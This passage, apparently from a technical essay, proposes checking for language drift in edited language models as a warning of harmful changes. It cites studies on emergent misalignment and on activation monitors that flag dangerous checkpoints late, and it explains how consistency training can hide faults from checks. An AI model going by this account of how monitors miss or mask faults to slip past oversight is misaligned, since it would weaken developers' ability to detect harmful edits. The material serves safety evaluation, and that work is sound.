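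The closest evidence on harm comes from Nikkumbh and colleagues. They applied only a fraction of the weight changes from one of their fine-tuning runs. They also tried two random changes of the same size as the full change.

| Weight change | Rise in flagged Korean answers (points) | Change in task score (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 5.5 | −0.24 |
| 75% | 9.3 | −0.32 |
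| 100% | 14.1 | −0.38 |
| Random, first draw | 0.3 | +0.02 |
| Random, second draw | −0.3 | +0.04 |

At 25% strength, the guard flagged more Korean answers, although the fall in the task score was too small to distinguish from zero. If the rise is real, language drift would have to appear at an even lower strength to give a warning. But changes in how the model writes also affect the guard's verdicts. When Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the 25% test with two more training runs and subtracted the change in the guard's verdicts on harmless requests, the rise was no longer statistically detectable. A scaled-down change also isn't the same as an earlier point in training.

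Timing results from Nghiem and colleagues suggest that early warning is hard even with a signal much more specific than language drift. They tracked activations along seven directions related to alignment, such as honesty and harmlessness, and checked four models every ten training steps. Their monitor missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints. However, in the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, giving a median lead of zero.

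Language drift could in principle give an earlier warning, because some edits may disturb the choice of language before anything else. If Chinese is already almost as likely as English at one token, a small change can make Chinese more likely. But this applies only to models and prompts where the two languages are that close, and elsewhere the harm could come first. How much advance warning language drift gives is untested.

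### A check for language drift

A sensible check starts with the same prompts in several languages. Native speakers should review the translations. Those who examined samples of Hawkins and colleagues' training data found that 17% of the Irish translations were inaccurate, compared with 2% or less in every other language. Some prompts should name the language of the answer, some should imply it, and some should include retrieved passages in another language. The answers should be long enough to reveal a late switch.

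A check for language drift should include both prompts that resemble the data used for the edit and prompts that don't, with separate results for each. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the misaligned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Language drift may not follow the same pattern, but a check that used only general questions could miss an effect confined to one topic.

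The unedited model should answer the same prompts with the same settings as the edited one, because pairing the answers makes small changes easier to detect. In an invented example, the unedited model switches languages on 15 of 300 prompts and the edited one on 24, a rise from 5% to 8%. If each model had answered a separate set of 300 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +7 points, so the rise could be due to chance. But suppose the models answered the same prompts, and 12 prompts caused a switch in both models, 12 only in the edited one and 3 only in the unedited one. If the edit had no effect, the 15 prompts on which the models differ should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time.

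Checking more languages raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten languages and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 40% if the false alarms are independent. Developers should therefore set the threshold for the whole check in advance, using edits already known to be sound.

A matched random control helps show whether the drift comes from the content of the edit or just from its size. For fine-tuning, the control can be a random weight change as large as the real one in each part of the network, as in the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues. Several random draws are better than one, since a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless.

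The check can also look for movement toward another language before any answer switches. Let $d$ be a direction that separates the prompt's language from another one, and $\mu$ the average activation for each language in the unedited model. The edit's relative shift is then

$$\text{relative shift}=\frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{edited}}-\bar{h}_{\text{unedited}})\cdot d}{(\mu_{\text{other}}-\mu_{\text{prompt}})\cdot d}$$

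where each $\bar{h}$ is an average over the same prompts. If Korean activations average −5 along $d$ and English ones 5, an edit that moves the Korean average to −2 has a relative shift of 0.3. In the basin account, the output might not change until the shift is near 0.5, so this measure could rise while every answer was still in Korean. For a steering vector, developers can estimate the shift without generating any text, from the vector's overlap with $d$.

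*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives some support for looking this early in the network. It found that a model's choice of language depends partly on a small set of features in the final layers, which draw on information about language from early layers. Changing these features could suppress one language and substitute another. But an edit to the weights may also move the language directions, so developers should recompute and retest $d$ in the edited model.

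Even a perfect projection would be a better warning of language switches than of other harm. Nghiem and colleagues also tried their monitor with seven directions for concepts unrelated to alignment, including formality, humour and warmth. With these, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 1.8% for the alignment directions and 43.9% for random ones. They didn't test a language direction, but it seems likely to resemble the unrelated directions more than the alignment ones.

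### How the check compares with other tests

Output divergence, usually the KL divergence between next-token distributions, always includes any change of language. If each token belongs to one language $\ell$, with a separate group for digits and punctuation, the divergence between the unedited distribution $p$ and the edited one $q$ splits into two parts:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=D(p_{\text{lang}}\,\|\,q_{\text{lang}})+\sum_{\ell}p_{\text{lang}}(\ell)\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid\ell)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\ell)\big)$$

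The first part of the divergence compares only the total probability of each language, and the second covers changes in word choice within a language. Suppose an edit raises the total probability of Chinese tokens from 2% to 10% and lowers that of English tokens from 98% to 90%. The first part is then 0.051. If the total divergence is 0.30, about 17% of it comes from the change of language.

Neither part can be negative, so the total divergence is at least as large as the language part. A language check therefore can't detect a change in these probabilities that divergence misses. But it does show what changed, while a divergence of 0.30 could come from a new writing style, a corrected fact or a lost refusal. Measures of overall change inside the model have the same problem. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless advice in response to the same questions about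 extreme sports. In Llama, training on the harmless advice moved the activations 72% as far along the seven directions as training on the dangerous advice did, but caused almost no misalignment.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, and it can barely change when an edit makes the model switch languages. Suppose an edit makes a model start 10% of its English answers in Chinese, so the first token of an English text becomes 10% less likely. The test supplies the rest of the text, which keeps the model in English. Over 100 tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.105/100, or about 0.001, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.01. Checking the language of the model's answers would reveal the switch in about one in ten.

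Perplexity can also miss harm unrelated to language. Hawkins and colleagues saw no sign of damage in their models' English perplexity, even where compliance with harmful requests had more than doubled. Scores on a short general-knowledge test didn't track the harm consistently either, as compliance rose with improving scores in some models and with falling scores in others.

Task tests find lost abilities, including some that leave the output language unchanged, but they are less useful for finding changes in which requests a model will answer. Nikkumbh and colleagues also fine-tuned Tiny Aya to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries improved by about eight points on the ROUGE scale, partly because they became shorter, but the share of harmful requests in Korean that drew a flagged answer rose by 4.5 percentage points.

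The most direct way to find harmful answers is to ask for them in every language the model will be used in. This is no longer very expensive for small models. Nikkumbh and colleagues ran their main fine-tuning on a laptop, and 43 further jobs on rented processors cost $39.60 at list prices. Human reading takes longer, but one reader got through 640 rows in under two hours. An indirect warning becomes less useful as such tests get cheaper. A language check may still be worth adding because it can reuse the answers from these tests and may reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the mismatched training pairs that caused the language switches in Opus 4.6.

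### Why rewarding consistency can hide a fault

Developers often train away language drift. A language consistency reward makes switches less common whatever their cause, so it can hide a fault without fixing it. If Anthropic had only penalised the Russian replies from Opus 4.6, the model might have answered in English but still guessed that the user was Russian, and that guess could have affected its advice. Unlearning has a similar risk, since a model that stops giving supposedly forgotten facts in Chinese may still store them.

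In the invented example, suppose that such a reward prevents 90% of drift cases, whether the edit is harmful or sound. Drift would then follow an average of 0.6 of the 10 harmful edits and 0.9 of the 90 sound ones. Alarms would still be correct 40% of the time, so they would seem as reliable as before, but they would catch only 6% of the harmful edits, down from 60%.

Changes to how a model picks its tokens can hide drift even more directly. Li, Xu and Xie reduced drift in retrieval-augmented generation by lowering the scores of tokens from other languages as the model generated text, which also improved the quality of the answers. This leaves the weights unchanged, so any fault in them remains. Users may well prefer the corrected output, but developers should check for drift with the correction switched off.

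Rewarding consistency can repair the cause of a language switch rather than hide it when the cause is a failed conversion into the right language. In *PolyFact* (2026), a model that should have answered in Spanish identified the right city but ranked the English name *London* well above the Spanish *Londres* in its later layers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded consistent answers across languages, *Londres* rose in the early layers and overtook *London* in the later ones. The training seems to have repaired the conversion into Spanish.

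To tell whether consistency training fixed a fault or only hid it, developers need a measure that the training didn't reward. They could look inside the model, as *PolyFact* did, or test for the original harm in several languages, with a judge that ignores the language of each answer. They should also keep a copy of the model from before the consistency training and apply each new edit to both versions. If an edit causes drift only in the earlier version, the later one may have the same fault without the drift that would reveal it.
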